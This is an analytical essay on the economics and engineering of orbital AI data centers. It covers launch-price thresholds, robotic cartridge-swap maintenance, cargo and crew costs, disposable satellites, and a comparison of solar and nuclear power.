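Forethought's launch-price threshold of $250 per kilogram applies only to electricity. A Starlink-type array that supplies 1 kW continuously weighs 17.6 kg and costs about $1,200 to make. Launching it at that price brings the total to about $5,600, the same as for a solar plant on Earth with batteries and gas backup. Including the rest of the satellite lowers the threshold to about $100 per kilogram.

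Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use a launch price of $200 per kilogram and compare the cost of launching a satellite with a ground data center's electricity bill. Their example is the Starlink v2 mini, which weighs 575 kg and has solar panels that they estimate produce 28 kW. Spread over five years, launch costs about $810 a year per kilowatt. US data centers pay $570 to $3,000 a year for the same amount of electricity.

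The 28 kW figure is the panels' output when new. Turyshev's base case needs 1.69 kW of new array for each kilowatt of computing. Applying that ratio would raise the Starlink figure from 20.5 to about 35 kg/kW and the launch cost to about $1,400 a year, which is still within the range of electricity bills. Google and Turyshev therefore disagree little about mass, although a communications satellite is an imperfect model for one full of AI chips.

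Google's comparison leaves out the cost of constructing the satellite and the cost of the building it would replace on Earth. At 40 kg/kW, launch at $200 per kilogram would use $8,000 per kilowatt of Turyshev's lowest benchmark, leaving only $50 per kilogram for construction. The Suncatcher paper states that its calculation is not a full economic analysis.

Its forecast of $200 per kilogram by about 2035 assumes that launch gets 20% cheaper each time SpaceX doubles the total mass it has launched. Starting from Falcon Heavy's $1,800 per kilogram at 400 t, that mass would have to double nearly ten times for the price to reach $200. SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 t, or about 180 full Starships a year for ten years. Launching 104,000 t would bring the price to $300.

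The forecast depends heavily on where the curve starts. Forethought counts about 2,500 Starlink satellites launched in 2025, which would weigh about 1,400 t at 575 kg each. By the same rule, that mass alone should have cut the price from $1,800 to about $1,100, but Forethought puts it at roughly $1,500 in early 2026. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that reaching their target probably requires a new rocket like Starship.

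The highest threshold comes from the European Space Policy Institute (ESPI) in Vienna, which published *Data Centres in Space* in November 2025. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) worked on its cost model, which compares two 1 GW orbital designs with data centers on the ground (TUM, *Space-Based Data Centres*). ESPI concluded that launch would have to cost less than $400 per kilogram (Euronews, *Europe risks falling behind in space data centre race new report warns*, 2025).

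At 40 kg/kW, launching at $400 per kilogram would cost $16,000 per kilowatt. Launch alone would exceed Turyshev's lowest benchmark, while the middle one would leave $100 per kilogram for construction. The European threshold meets his test only with a lighter satellite, very cheap construction or an expensive alternative on Earth. The European Space Agency is aiming for €280 per kilogram, about $320, with a new heavy rocket, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Alessandro Golkar, the TUM professor who worked on the study, called orbital data centers an ambitious target that would need substantial capital and a long time to reach.

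The table compares Turyshev's estimate with the four others that bear most directly on his mass figure.

| Estimate | Mass per kilowatt | Launch price considered | Satellite life | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turyshev | 34 to 59 kg | $3,360 per kg (current) | 5 years | General computing needs launch and construction at $250 to $1,000 per kg combined |
| Gaalema and colleagues | 8.9 to 9.5 kg | Left open | About 5 years | One Starship could carry 16 MW, but the cost is uncertain |
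| Penn tethered design | 5 kg, nodes only | Left open | About 5 years | Feasible for inference |
| Forethought | 35 to 44 kg, implied | $50 to $250 per kg | 5 years | Matches Earth at about $100 per kg |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | About 35 kg, converted | $200 per kg | 5 years | Launch could cost about as much as electricity on Earth |

### Estimates that put less weight on launch price

The consulting firm BCG is closer to Turyshev's conclusion. It estimates that an orbital data center would currently cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on Earth. BCG expects large orbital data centers to become technically feasible within five to ten years, but considers them unlikely to compete on cost.

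The University of Virginia's security institute, NSDPI, gives more weight to strategy in its May 2026 study. It cites China's Three-Body constellation, which it expects to become part of a wider military and intelligence system, and the ground stations China is building with partners in Africa and South America. NSDPI recommends that the US update its regulations and plan for secure AI computing in orbit.

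NSDPI's energy argument is weaker. It states that about 95% of solar energy is lost before reaching Earth, which would give a panel in orbit a twentyfold advantage. Forethought estimates an advantage of three to five times, and even the Suncatcher paper claims at most eight.

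## August 2026: repair and replacement by robots

In his April paper, Turyshev accounted for breakdowns with spare capacity and newly launched satellites, without any repair in orbit. His August paper, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, is about repair. He supposes that someone has already decided to build an orbital data center, and works out which robots, spare parts and cargo flights would keep it running for 10 to 15 years. He doesn't argue in this paper that orbital data centers make money.

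### The reference cluster

The cluster has ten working nodes of 100 kW and an eleventh in reserve. Its computers sit in about 200 compute cartridges, replaceable modules that use 5 kW each and weigh 20 to 35 kg. Turyshev assumes 25 kg each in his calculations, so all 200 weigh 5 t, less than a tenth of the cluster's mass. The cartridges go out of date first, and he expects the operator to replace them every three to five years and keep the frames around them for 10 to 15.

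Making a satellite repairable adds weight, because the cartridges need latches and the coolant lines need extra valves. The robots and the spare parts also have to be in orbit before anything breaks. Turyshev adds this up for three cases.

| Part of the cluster | Light case | Middle case | Heavy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten working nodes | 40 t | 49 t | 59 t |
| Robots, latches, valves and other service equipment | 3 t | 5 t | 7.5 t |
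| Stock of spare parts | 2 t | 2.25 t | 2.5 t |
| Reserve node | 4 t | 5 t | 6 t |
| Total | 49 t | 61.25 t | 75 t |

He rounds the totals to 50 to 75 kg/kW and calls them planning allowances because he has not yet worked out the structure, the full cooling network or the service depot. In his April cost test, the middle case would leave $163 to $653 per kilogram for launch and construction combined, compared with $250 to $1,000 at 40 kg/kW. In return, the satellite should last 10 to 15 years, compared with five in the main April example.

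The reserve node shortens outages. If the cluster loses one node every five years and the operator waits 180 days for a replacement from Earth, the cluster loses about 1% of its computing on average. Switching on the reserve node within a day cuts the loss to 0.0055%. Turyshev wants the cluster to deliver at least 99.95% of its full capacity, so waiting for a replacement would cause about 20 times the allowed loss.

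### Replaceable parts and the machines that handle them

Turyshev puts the computers in unpressurized bays. A pressurized hall would allow air cooling and let technicians reach the cables, as in a data center on the ground, but it would need airlocks and fire suppression, and the heat would still have to leave through the same radiators. To allow repairs without technicians, he divides the satellite into orbital replacement units, parts that a robot can remove and replace, and sorts them into four levels.

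| Level | Typical parts | Weight | How the operator replaces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute cartridges, storage, optical transceivers | 1 to 35 kg | Automated cartridge changer |
| 2 | Power converters, batteries, pumps, switches | 50 to 150 kg | Fixed robot arm with six or seven joints |
| 3 | Radiator panels, solar units, laser terminals | 100 to 500 kg | Large external arm or a visiting spacecraft |
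| 4 | A whole node | Several tonnes | Reserve node takes over until a new one arrives |

The cartridge changer resembles the machine that fetches tapes in a digital archive. It moves along fixed paths and does the same job every time, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a general-purpose arm. Other robots on rails would carry parts between the store and the nodes. Turyshev sees no reason to build humanoid robots unless they have to work on equipment made for people.

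Small free-flying craft could inspect the outside of the satellites, but they would be poor at repairs. A craft that pushes a connector into its socket also pushes itself backward, and the force can make a large, flexible node sway. An arm braced against the node avoids this.

The radiators have to be replaceable in sections too. Each node has at least four separate coolant loops and about ten radiator panels of 20 to 30 m². A puncture would reduce one node's cooling by about a tenth, and its computers could slow down until a robot replaced the panel.

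### A year of work on one megawatt

Turyshev estimates the workload by listing 14 kinds of part and giving each a yearly failure rate. He multiplies each rate by the number of parts of that kind to get the expected repairs per year. For example, with 200 cartridges and a 12% failure rate, 24 cartridges fail each year. He then adds planned refresh, the scheduled replacement of working hardware that is aging or outdated. The table groups his 14 kinds into eight.

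| Parts | Number | Repairs per year | Planned replacement every | Planned replacements per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cartridges | 200 | 24.0 | 4 years | 50 |
| Storage modules | 700 | 21.0 | 5 years | 140 |
| Transceivers and network switches | 440 | 13.2 | 6 to 7 years | 70 to 75 |
| Power converters and distribution units | 200 | 3.8 | 10 years | 20 |
| Batteries | 20 | 0.8 | 6 years | 3 to 4 |
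| Pumps, valves and thermal controllers | 340 | 3.4 | 10 years | 30 to 35 |
| Laser terminals, steering, propulsion and robots | 70 | 2.9 | 8 to 10 years | 5 to 10 |
| Solar and radiator units | 200 | 1.1 | 10 to 15 years | 5 to 15 (parts only) |
| Total | | 70.2 | | 323 to 349 |

Together these make 393 to 419 operations a year, more than one a day. There are between four and five times as many planned replacements as repairs, so the operator's chosen schedule determines most of the work. Refreshing the cartridges every five years instead of every four would remove ten operations a year.

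Turyshev adds repairs to planned replacements because he assumes that a failed cartridge gets a spare of the same generation and that the whole generation retires on a fixed date. If each new cartridge were instead due for replacement four years after its own installation, the operator would need about 39 planned swaps a year, not 50.

The failure rates are design targets and don't come from flight records. The 12% for cartridges looks low if chips fail as often as they do on the ground. A 5 kW cartridge could power about seven Nvidia H100s, and Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year. At that rate, about 126 chips in the cluster would fail each year. If each failure required a new cartridge, repairs would rise from 70 to about 170 a year and cargo would rise by 2.5 t. The operator could also leave a cartridge running with six working chips, which would avoid the swap but lose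 some computing power.

The battery figures are also low. Twenty 35 kg modules weigh 0.7 t, but Turyshev later found that a 1 MW cluster needs 6.46 t of batteries to get through the seasonal eclipses. Replacing that much every six years would add about 1 t of cargo and about 27 planned operations a year. However, batteries used only a few weeks a year might last longer than six years.

#### Robot-hours

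Repairs take 87 to 172 robot-hours a year and planned replacements about 422. Inspection, calibration and cargo handling add 50 to 100, and Turyshev rounds the total to between 560 and 700. A robot can do about 3,500 hours of productive work a year, so on average the cluster needs only a fifth of one robot's working time.

The upper figure should be higher, because Turyshev counts every planned job at its shortest duration. At the longest durations in his tables, the planned work would take about twice as long, bringing the total to more than 1,100 hours, which one robot could still manage.

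He nevertheless wants three or four robots, in case one breaks. If each of four robots works 95% of the time, they fail independently, and any two can handle an emergency, at least two are available 99.95% of the time. A software fault that stopped all four for 0.1% of the time would triple the time with fewer than two available.

#### Cargo

New parts have to come from Earth. Turyshev adds up the yearly cargo for one megawatt:

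| Cargo | Tonnes per year |
|---|---|
| Parts for repairs | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Planned replacements | 2.9 to 4.0 |
| Replacements for lost nodes | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Propellant, coolant and other supplies | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Packaging | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Total | 5.3 to 9.0 |

His middle estimate is 6.6 t a year, so in about nine years the operator would launch cargo equal to the cluster's original weight. At Falcon 9's list price of $3,360 per kilogram, the launches alone would cost about $22,000 per kilowatt each year, more than the one-time cost per kilowatt of many data-center buildings on Earth. At $93 per kilogram, Forethought's estimate for a Starship whose stages each fly ten times, they would cost about $600 per kilowatt each year.

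The figure for lost nodes depends on very reliable satellites. Turyshev allows for 1 to 3% of nodes failing completely each year, whereas his main case in April was 10%. At 10%, replacing nodes would take 5 t a year, nearly as much as all the other cargo combined. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 node-years without a loss, or 30 years for a ten-node cluster by itself.

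The operator also needs spare cartridges in orbit, because cargo takes about six months to arrive. On average, 12 cartridges should fail in that time, with a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5. Turyshev adds 2.33 standard deviations to the average to give a 99% chance that the stock lasts, which brings it to 21 spares. If the delivery time varied by three months either way, the same formula would give 29 spares. A manufacturing defect shared by a whole batch could use up either stock at once.

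### From one megawatt to a gigawatt

Turyshev scales his figures up to 1 GW almost in proportion.

| Cluster | Mass in orbit | Cargo per year | Operations per year | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 50 to 75 t | 5.3 to 9.0 t | About 400 | 3 to 4 |
| 10 MW | 500 to 750 t | 53 to 90 t | About 4,000 | 5 to 7 |
| 100 MW | 5,000 to 7,500 t | 530 to 900 t | About 40,000 | 25 to 35 |
| 1 GW | 50,000 to 75,000 t | 5,300 to 9,000 t | About 400,000 | 250 to 350 |

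In a 1 GW cluster, robots would start a new operation about every 80 seconds. The cluster would need an average of 14.5 to 24.7 t of cargo a day, and Universe Today points out that nobody yet has the launch capacity to deliver that much. If a Starship carried 100 t, supplying the cluster would take 53 to 90 of the 145 flights a year that US regulators currently allow. Building the cluster would take at least 500 flights.

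The gigawatt cluster has enough work to keep 160 to 200 robots busy all the time, but it needs more than that to prevent long queues. In a simple queue, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of time the robots are busy. Jobs wait about ten times as long when the robots are busy 95% of the time as when they are busy 65% of the time. Turyshev plans for 60 to 70%, so the cluster would need 229 to 333 robots before reserves. With the longest job durations, it could need more than 500.

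Spare parts are slightly easier to manage in larger clusters because random variation matters less in a large group. The stock of spare cartridges falls from 525 kg per megawatt in the smallest cluster to about 320 kg at 100 MW. A robot or tug still has to carry each part to the node that needs it, which could be slow if the nodes are in different orbits.

### Swapping one cartridge

Software first has to find the fault. The one-megawatt cluster has about 100,000 sensor channels, and checking each once a second produces 8.6 billion readings a day. To keep false alarms to one every ten days, each reading must have less than about a one in 86 billion chance of triggering one. A threshold that strict would miss faults that develop slowly. Turyshev therefore has the software act on single readings only in an emergency, and otherwise look for changes that persist or appear on several sensors.

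Once the software has chosen a cartridge, it confirms that a compatible spare is in stock. It then moves the cartridge's work to other computers and checks that they have a complete copy of the data. Users should notice at most a short interruption.

Next, the system cuts the power, and only then the coolant. Without cooling, a 25 kg cartridge that still draws 5 kW and stores 500 joules per kilogram for each degree would heat up by 5,000/(25 × 500), or 0.4 °C per second. If the chips can stand another 25 °C, they overheat in about a minute, or in 50 seconds in the lightest cartridges, which weigh 20 kg. Moving the work elsewhere could take longer, so if the coolant fails unexpectedly, a circuit inside the cartridge has to cut the power within a few seconds without waiting for software or a command from Earth.

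The capacitors that smooth the cartridge's power supply stay charged after the power is off. They store an energy of ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage, so 10 millifarads at 400 volts stores 800 joules. If a robot pulled the connector apart while the capacitors were charged, the energy could escape as an arc and damage the connector or weld the robot's gripper to it. The system therefore drains the capacitors and measures their voltage, and a mechanical lock holds the connector shut until that voltage is safe.

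The changer grips the cartridge before releasing the latch, so the cartridge can't drift away. It pulls the cartridge out while sensors detect any unusual force, inspects the empty bay, and slides in the replacement. Tests then check for electrical faults and coolant leaks and measure the quality of the optical link. The new cartridge loads approved software and runs trial work on a separate network before it joins the cluster.

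Turyshev expects the whole job to take 1 to 1.5 hours. Testing is the longest stage, at 15 to 36 minutes. If a step fails, the changer must keep hold of the cartridge and the power must stay off, even if the satellite has lost contact with the ground.

Making planned replacements faster would hardly improve the service, because they account for only a twenty-fifth of the capacity loss Turyshev allows the cluster, which is 0.05% over a year. He reserves almost half of that allowance for general margin and for faults that affect many parts at once, such as a bad software update.

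### How often a robot may fail

A robot that fails to finish a job can try again, change tools or hand the job to another robot. Turyshev requires that no more than one operation in 1,000 need outside help after these attempts, and he aims for one in 10,000. Outside help means a visiting servicing spacecraft or, as a last resort, astronauts.

If one in 1,000 operations needs help, a 1 MW cluster would need it about once every two and a half years, and a 1 GW cluster 400 times a year. At one in 100, the 1 GW cluster would need help 4,000 times a year. Permanent failures have to be much rarer. The 1 MW cluster carries out about 4,800 operations in 12 years, so keeping the chance of even one permanent failure below 5% requires a rate of no more than about one in 93,000.

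Repeated attempts help only if they fail for different reasons. A bent latch can defeat every robot that tries to open it. Turyshev gives a formula for this:

rate of outside help = β × p₁ + (1 − β) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that the first attempt fails, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the chances that the three fallbacks (a retry, a new tool and a second robot) also fail. β is the share of first failures that no fallback can fix. Suppose the first attempt fails 5% of the time and each fallback fails 10% of the time. If β is zero, one job in 20,000 needs outside help. If β is 10%, about one in 200 does, which is five times Turyshev's limit. Designers would therefore gain more from a second way to release a stuck latch than from another robot.

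Robots would have to complete about 3,000 representative operations without help to show, with 95% confidence, that they meet the limit of needing it in fewer than one in 1,000. That is seven and a half years of work for the one-megawatt cluster. Engineers can do most of the trials on the ground, where Turyshev calls for at least 10,000 cycles, but ground tests can't fully reproduce weightlessness and the movement of a large satellite.

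#### The record in orbit

The nearest precedent for a cartridge swap is Orbital Express, a 2007 demonstration in which one spacecraft serviced another built for the purpose. Boeing (2007), which developed the servicing craft, reported that the craft transferred fuel and a battery and replaced a computer. Boeing's mission summary lists eight transfers of replaceable units, about as many as Turyshev's cluster would need in a week. Even if all eight succeeded, they would show only that the failure rate was below 31%.

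Robots have worked for much longer on the International Space Station. Dextre, a two-armed Canadian robot, first replaced defective equipment there in August 2011, when it changed a faulty circuit-breaker box, a job that spacewalkers had done until then (Canadian Space Agency, 2011). *Canada and the International Space Station Program* (Marceau, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2025) describes harder jobs since then. Dextre has unscrewed caps and cut protective blankets in refueling tests, and in June 2024 it exchanged three cameras, one of them on its own body.

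These robots show that delicate repairs are possible without an astronaut outside. But controllers on the ground direct nearly all of their work, and sent about 360,000 commands in five years. Turyshev's cartridge changers would have to work mostly by themselves. The station's large arm, Canadarm2, caught its 50th visiting spacecraft in 2024, 15 years after its first, while the one-megawatt cluster would complete 50 operations in about six weeks.

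Canadarm2 has also needed people to repair it. Howell and Jones (2026), in *Canadarm2 is the Hardest Working Robot in Space*, report that one of its joints broke in May 2026. On 30 June two astronauts spent almost seven and a half hours replacing it. They had to take off one of the arm's hands and two working joints to reach it. A bolt then spun freely until they pushed on it from the side. Crews had already repaired the arm in 2002, 2017 and 2018.

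Four crew repairs in 25 years is a good record for a machine designed to last 15 years. But Turyshev expects 1.2 major robot parts to fail per megawatt each year in his cluster, with no crew nearby. He wants robots that can replace each other's joints and cameras, and rails and winches that can move a failed robot without relying on its power. He rates robot-to-robot repair among the least mature technologies in the design.

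The next test in orbit will involve a different kind of servicing. DARPA, the US defense research agency, and a Northrop Grumman subsidiary launched a spacecraft with two robot arms on 21 July 2026, according to the agency's *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites Lifts Off* (2026). The spacecraft will take about a year to reach geostationary orbit, where it is meant to inspect and repair satellites that were not designed to be serviced, and to attach small propulsion units to extend their working lives. Each of these jobs is harder than changing a cartridge, but there will be far fewer of them than cartridge changes.

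### When human crews would pay

Turyshev considers occasional visits by people, working stays of 30 to 90 days, and permanent crews. Even on a station with a permanent crew, he would have robots do the routine work. People would handle problems nobody had planned for, such as a tangled cable or a leak that the sensors can't locate.

#### Occasional visits

Suppose a visit costs $200 million and restores part of a cluster three months sooner than robots could. If a megawatt of computing is worth $100 million a year, the visit pays for itself if it restores at least 8 MW. On this basis, Turyshev expects visits to become worthwhile for clusters of tens of megawatts.

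The $100 million is very high. By Forethought's figures, a grid-connected data center on Earth costs about $7.5 million per megawatt each year, including chips. If computing in orbit were worth only that much, the visit would have to restore 107 MW to break even. A mission that rescued hardware the operator would otherwise lose could break even with far fewer megawatts. If that hardware cost about $35 million per megawatt to replace, roughly Forethought's figure for a new orbital data center, saving 6 MW would cover the $200 million.

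#### Longer stays and permanent crews

Turyshev expects it to make sense for crews to stay and work at data centers of tens to hundreds of megawatts. They would live in a service module of 20 to 50 t while clearing a backlog of difficult repairs and installing upgrades.

A permanent crew would be justified only if it had enough work and produced enough economic benefit. Four to six technicians can do about 6,000 to 10,000 hours of technical work a year. In Turyshev's middle case, each megawatt needs about 35 hours a year, so a cluster of around 230 MW would keep the crew fully occupied. But 30 of the 35 hours are planned work that he assigns to people, and fewer than five come from jobs the robots couldn't finish. If robots did all the planned work, the cluster would have to reach about 1.7 GW to keep the crew fully occupied.

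The permanent crew would cost $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion a year, including its share of the habitat and transport. Turyshev's central example uses $0.8 billion. He assumes that faster repairs raise the computing delivered by 1%, worth $1 million a year per megawatt, and that other savings add $0.5 million. With a total benefit of $1.5 million per megawatt, the crew would break even at 533 MW. Other inputs within his ranges put the break-even size between 0.1 and 5 GW. If computing were worth $7.5 million per megawatt-year, the break-even size in the central example would rise to about 1.4 GW.

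Even at 1 GW, the crew would be a large expense. Turyshev converts its $0.8 billion a year into an upfront cost of $8 billion, or $8,000 per kilowatt, which is most of his lowest benchmark for the cost of an entire data center on Earth. Sharing the habitat with other space businesses would lower the expense. For the first cluster, he recommends only docking points, handholds and ways to isolate dangerous equipment. These would weigh 0.2 to 0.5 t in total and let a crew visit later.

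### Disposable satellites

Universe Today reports that companies plan to skip repairs, launching extra hardware to cover failures and letting whole satellites burn up when their chips are out of date. The tethered design in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* works this way too. Engines at each end would bring the data center down after about five years. If it stopped responding, air resistance would take up to 30 years to bring it down from its 1,600 km orbit.

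Turyshev objects to disposing of whole nodes because of the weight of hardware thrown away. Replacing ten 5 t nodes every four years takes 12.5 t of new hardware a year, while replacing only their cartridges takes 1.25 t. He concludes that disposal suits early demonstrations and clusters of up to a few megawatts, but that cartridge replacement is essential at 10 MW and above.

The tenfold difference exaggerates the saving, because a serviced cluster also needs new pumps, storage modules, packaging and much else, which bring its total cargo to 6.6 t a year in Turyshev's middle case. But if 12% of the disposable cluster's cartridges and 1.5% of its nodes fail each year and nobody replaces them, it needs about 29% more capacity at launch to deliver the same average output over four years. The table compares the two clusters over 12 years on these assumptions.

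| | Serviced cluster | Disposable cluster |
|---|---|---|
| First launch | 61 t | 65 t |
| Later launches | 79 t | 129 t |
| Total over 12 years | 140 t | 194 t |

Servicing saves a little over a quarter of the launched weight. Turyshev's target for a mature system, 3 to 5 t of cargo a year, would raise the saving to between 38 and 50%, while his upper estimate of 9 t would reduce it to about 13%. He doesn't estimate the cost of developing or building the robots, so a serviced cluster could still cost more despite being lighter.

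The case for disposal over repair is stronger for lighter satellites. At 10 kg/kW, close to SpaceX's target, a disposable one-megawatt cluster would need only about 39 t of launches over 12 years. Turyshev's service equipment and spare parts add 5 to 10 kg/kW, which would make such a satellite at least 50% heavier. The thinnest designs may also have no removable cartridge. In the integrated panels that Gaalema and colleagues propose, for example, the chips are attached to the radiator that cools them.

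Disposal also becomes more attractive if the solar arrays wear out almost as fast as the chips. The International Space Station's arrays could produce 240 kW in 2009 but only 160 kW by 2021, when NASA began adding new ones, according to Marceau and colleagues. At that rate, an array keeps about 84% of its output after five years, close to the 85% Turyshev assumes for the end of a satellite's life. After 15 years it would keep only about 60%. A serviced cluster would need either a much larger array initially or new panels later, and Turyshev's cargo estimate doesn't include replacing whole panels. Adding six new arrays to the station took 15 spacewalks.

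Both approaches would return a lot of hardware to the atmosphere. A disposable 1 GW cluster would burn up at least 2,500 nodes a year, or about seven a day. A serviced one would have to dispose of thousands of tonnes of old parts a year. Turyshev wants the operator to send them down in closed containers so that none become debris.

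## The power-source paper: solar panels compared with nuclear reactors

Turyshev assumes solar power in his first two papers, but in the August one he briefly considers beamed power and fission reactors. With beamed power, another satellite or a ground station sends energy to a receiver. This only moves the generator's weight elsewhere, and an interruption could stop every computer that relied on the beam. A fission reactor works in the dark and needs no solar panels. Turyshev thinks reactors might compete with solar power at very large scale.

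In *Power-Architecture Crossovers in Orbital Computing*, Turyshev works out when a reactor would be a better choice than solar panels for a cluster with 1 MW of IT power. He finds that a compact reactor would save about ten metric tons compared with today's standard solar panels, according to Universe Today, but that several changes to the solar design could cancel the saving.

### What eclipses cost the solar version

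According to Universe Today, the solar version's arrays, batteries and radiators weigh 43 t, including 6.46 t of batteries for eclipses of up to 21 minutes. That eclipse length is well established. Hinode, a solar observatory in a dawn-dusk orbit at 680 km, has eclipses of up to 20 minutes, consistent with the formula that Cooper and Nikas use.

The satellite's time in shadow averages about an hour a day over a year, so without batteries the cluster would lose only about 4% of its computing time. Universe Today also gives a figure of about 5 hours and 13 minutes a day, which is true only at the worst point of the eclipse season.

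The batteries also look heavier than necessary. If the cluster's total load is still 1.25 MW, it uses 0.44 MWh in 21 minutes, so 6.46 t of batteries would supply only 68 Wh/kg. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev assumes 75 to 150 Wh/kg for complete battery systems at the end of their lives. At those values, the batteries would weigh 2.9 to 5.8 t.

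Eclipses make the array heavier too. By the April formula, an array that produces 100 W/kg would weigh 20.8 t with 21-minute eclipses and 16.0 t in permanent sunlight. The batteries and the extra array mass together add about 11.3 t, slightly more than the reactor's mass advantage.

### Waste heat at two temperatures

A reactor produces heat, and a converter, usually a turbine and generator, turns part of it into electricity. At 25% efficiency, the reactor has to produce 5 MW of heat to supply 1.25 MW of electricity, and the converter discards the other 3.75 MW. The computers and other equipment then turn the 1.25 MW back into heat, so the satellite has to shed all 5 MW, four times as much as the solar version.

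This is practical only because the converter's waste heat is very hot. A radiator at 700 K emits about 23 times as much heat per square meter as one at 320 K. In the August paper, Turyshev calculates that about 370 m² of radiator could shed the 3.75 MW at 700 K. Shedding all 5 MW near 350 K would take about 10,000 m².

However, discarding heat at a high temperature requires an even hotter reactor. The efficiency of any heat engine is at most 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the temperature of the heat source and T₂ is the temperature at which the engine discards heat. With T₂ at 700 K, an efficiency of 25% requires a source of at least 933 K. A converter with half the ideal efficiency would need a 1,400 K source to reach 25%, which is too hot for ordinary steel parts to last for years. Discarding heat at 600 K would lower the required source temperature to 1,200 K, but would nearly double the area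 of the hot radiator.

The computers still need their own cooling system, because they produce the same heat whatever powers them, and heat can't flow from a chip near 320 K into a radiator at 700 K. The nuclear version therefore needs only about 6% less cool radiator area than the solar version, according to Universe Today. The saving probably comes from equipment that only the solar version has. For example, batteries with 90% round-trip efficiency would add about 3% to the heat while they charge, and the electronics behind the array lose some power too.

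By the April formula, cool radiators at 320 K would cover about 4,100 m². Cutting that by 6% would save about 250 m², less than the 370 m² of hot radiator that the reactor adds. The satellite would still be much smaller overall, because it wouldn't need the 5,600 m² or more of solar array, so less debris would hit it.

### What removes the ten-tonne advantage

The ten-tonne difference already accounts for the reactor, its shielding and its converters, so the nuclear version has a mass of about 33 t, compared with 43 t for the solar version. The table shows estimates of how changes to the solar version would affect this difference. The estimates use the April formula for the array and scale the 6.46 t of batteries with the length of the eclipse.

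| Solar version | Change in its weight | Reactor's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn-dusk orbit, array at 100 W/kg | none | about 10 t |
| Array at 165 W/kg | −8 t | about 2 t |
| Array at 200 W/kg | −10 t | none |
| Orbit at 1,450 km, without eclipses | −11 t | none (solar is 1 t lighter) |
| Array at 30 W/kg | +49 t | about 59 t |
| Ordinary low orbit, 35-minute eclipses | +10 t | about 20 t |

A reactor would easily beat the 30 W/kg arrays typical of past missions. But if manufacturers can build arrays of 165 to 200 W/kg at the size a data center needs, the reactor loses most or all of its advantage.

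Raising the orbit to about 1,450 km has a similar effect without better arrays, but the operator has to hold the orbit's plane steady. Cooper and Nikas find that the plane can vary by a total of only 3.7° at 1,400 km before eclipses return, and by 12.4° at 1,500 km. Radiation is also stronger at these heights, and sending data to the ground takes more power. A satellite directly overhead at 1,450 km is 2.4 times as far away as one at 600 km, so the same beam arrives about one-sixth as strong.

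Staying in the lower orbit and switching the computers off during eclipses would also save up to 11 t, minus the mass of the batteries needed to keep essential equipment running. This may be the simplest alternative to a reactor for customers who can tolerate the interruptions.

Reactors make more sense where long periods of darkness are hard to avoid. In geostationary orbit, where many communications satellites operate, eclipses last up to 69 minutes, and Turyshev estimates that a solar-powered data center would need 9.6 to 19.2 t of batteries per megawatt to run through one.

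### Shielding and the boom

A running reactor gives off neutrons and gamma rays, which can flip bits and damage chips. Designers can place a dense shield between the reactor and the computers, called a shadow shield because it protects only the region behind it. They can also put the reactor at the end of a long boom, because the radiation weakens with the square of the distance. A longer boom allows a narrower shield, but the boom and its power cables add weight. Universe Today reports that this weight would further reduce the reactor's advantage.

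Any part of the satellite outside the shield's shadow can scatter neutrons toward the chips, so designers must either make the shadow wide enough to cover the large, cool radiators or accept some scattering.

NASA faced similar choices with Space Reactor-1 (SR-1) Freedom, a spacecraft it plans to launch toward Mars in late 2028. After a design review in October 2026, NASA chose a shorter boom to save weight. Better shielding and other design changes made this possible by allowing the reactor to sit closer to the rest of the spacecraft. But SR-1's power system is designed to produce only 20 kW of electricity. A 1.25 MW system with the same efficiency would give off about 60 times as much radiation and, with the same shield, would need a boom about eight times as long to keep the dose the same.

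### When a mix of both is lightest

A combination of nuclear and solar power is lightest if the data center has to keep 20% of its power for emergency operation during a 24-hour failure of its main power source. Supplying 20% of a megawatt for a day takes 4.8 MWh, or about 71 t of batteries at 68 Wh/kg. With those batteries, either source alone would weigh more than 100 t.

A satellite with 80% nuclear and 20% solar power would weigh about 36 t, according to Universe Today. If the reactor failed, the solar panels could supply the emergency power, so the satellite wouldn't need a day's worth of batteries.

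Universe Today adds that without this requirement, either source alone would be lighter than the mix. Its figures support this for the reactor, at about 33 t, but not for the standard solar version, at 43 t. Solar power alone would be lighter than the mix only if its arrays weighed less or the eclipses were shorter.

A cluster of independent nodes may not need the mix of power sources, because if one node's power source fails, the others aren't affected. The requirement is more relevant to a single large satellite, or to nodes that must each keep running after their own power source fails.

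### How long the reactor has to last

A reactor that lasts ten years would save about $190 in launch costs per kilowatt each year, by Turyshev's calculation. One that lasts only two years, as many experimental space reactors are designed to, would cost $783 more than solar power. If he divides the launch cost evenly over the reactor's life, both results fit this formula:

yearly saving per kilowatt = $433 − $2,432 / T

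Here T is the reactor's life in years, $2,432 is the cost of launching the nuclear equipment, and $433 is the yearly launch cost of the solar equipment it replaces. The saving is zero at about 5.6 years, so a reactor has to last longer than that to reduce launch costs. Beyond ten years the gain is small, and at 15 years the saving would be about $271 a year.

A saving of $190 per kilowatt per year comes to $1,900 per kilowatt over ten years, or $1.9 million for the whole cluster. For a weight advantage of ten tonnes, this implies a launch price of about $190 per kilogram, provided the solar equipment also lasts ten years. At Falcon 9's list price, the saving would be nearly 18 times as large. Cheap launches, which orbital data centers need anyway, therefore weaken the financial case for reactors.

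The calculation doesn't include the cost of developing or building the reactor. NASA has awarded a $39.3 million contract for SR-1's heat-rejection system alone, which is about as much as 20 one-megawatt clusters would save on launches over ten years.

### Disposal

Operators would have to raise a used reactor to a graveyard orbit at around 2,000 km, where it would stay indefinitely. They can let ordinary satellites burn up in the atmosphere, but a reactor would spread radioactive material as it fell.

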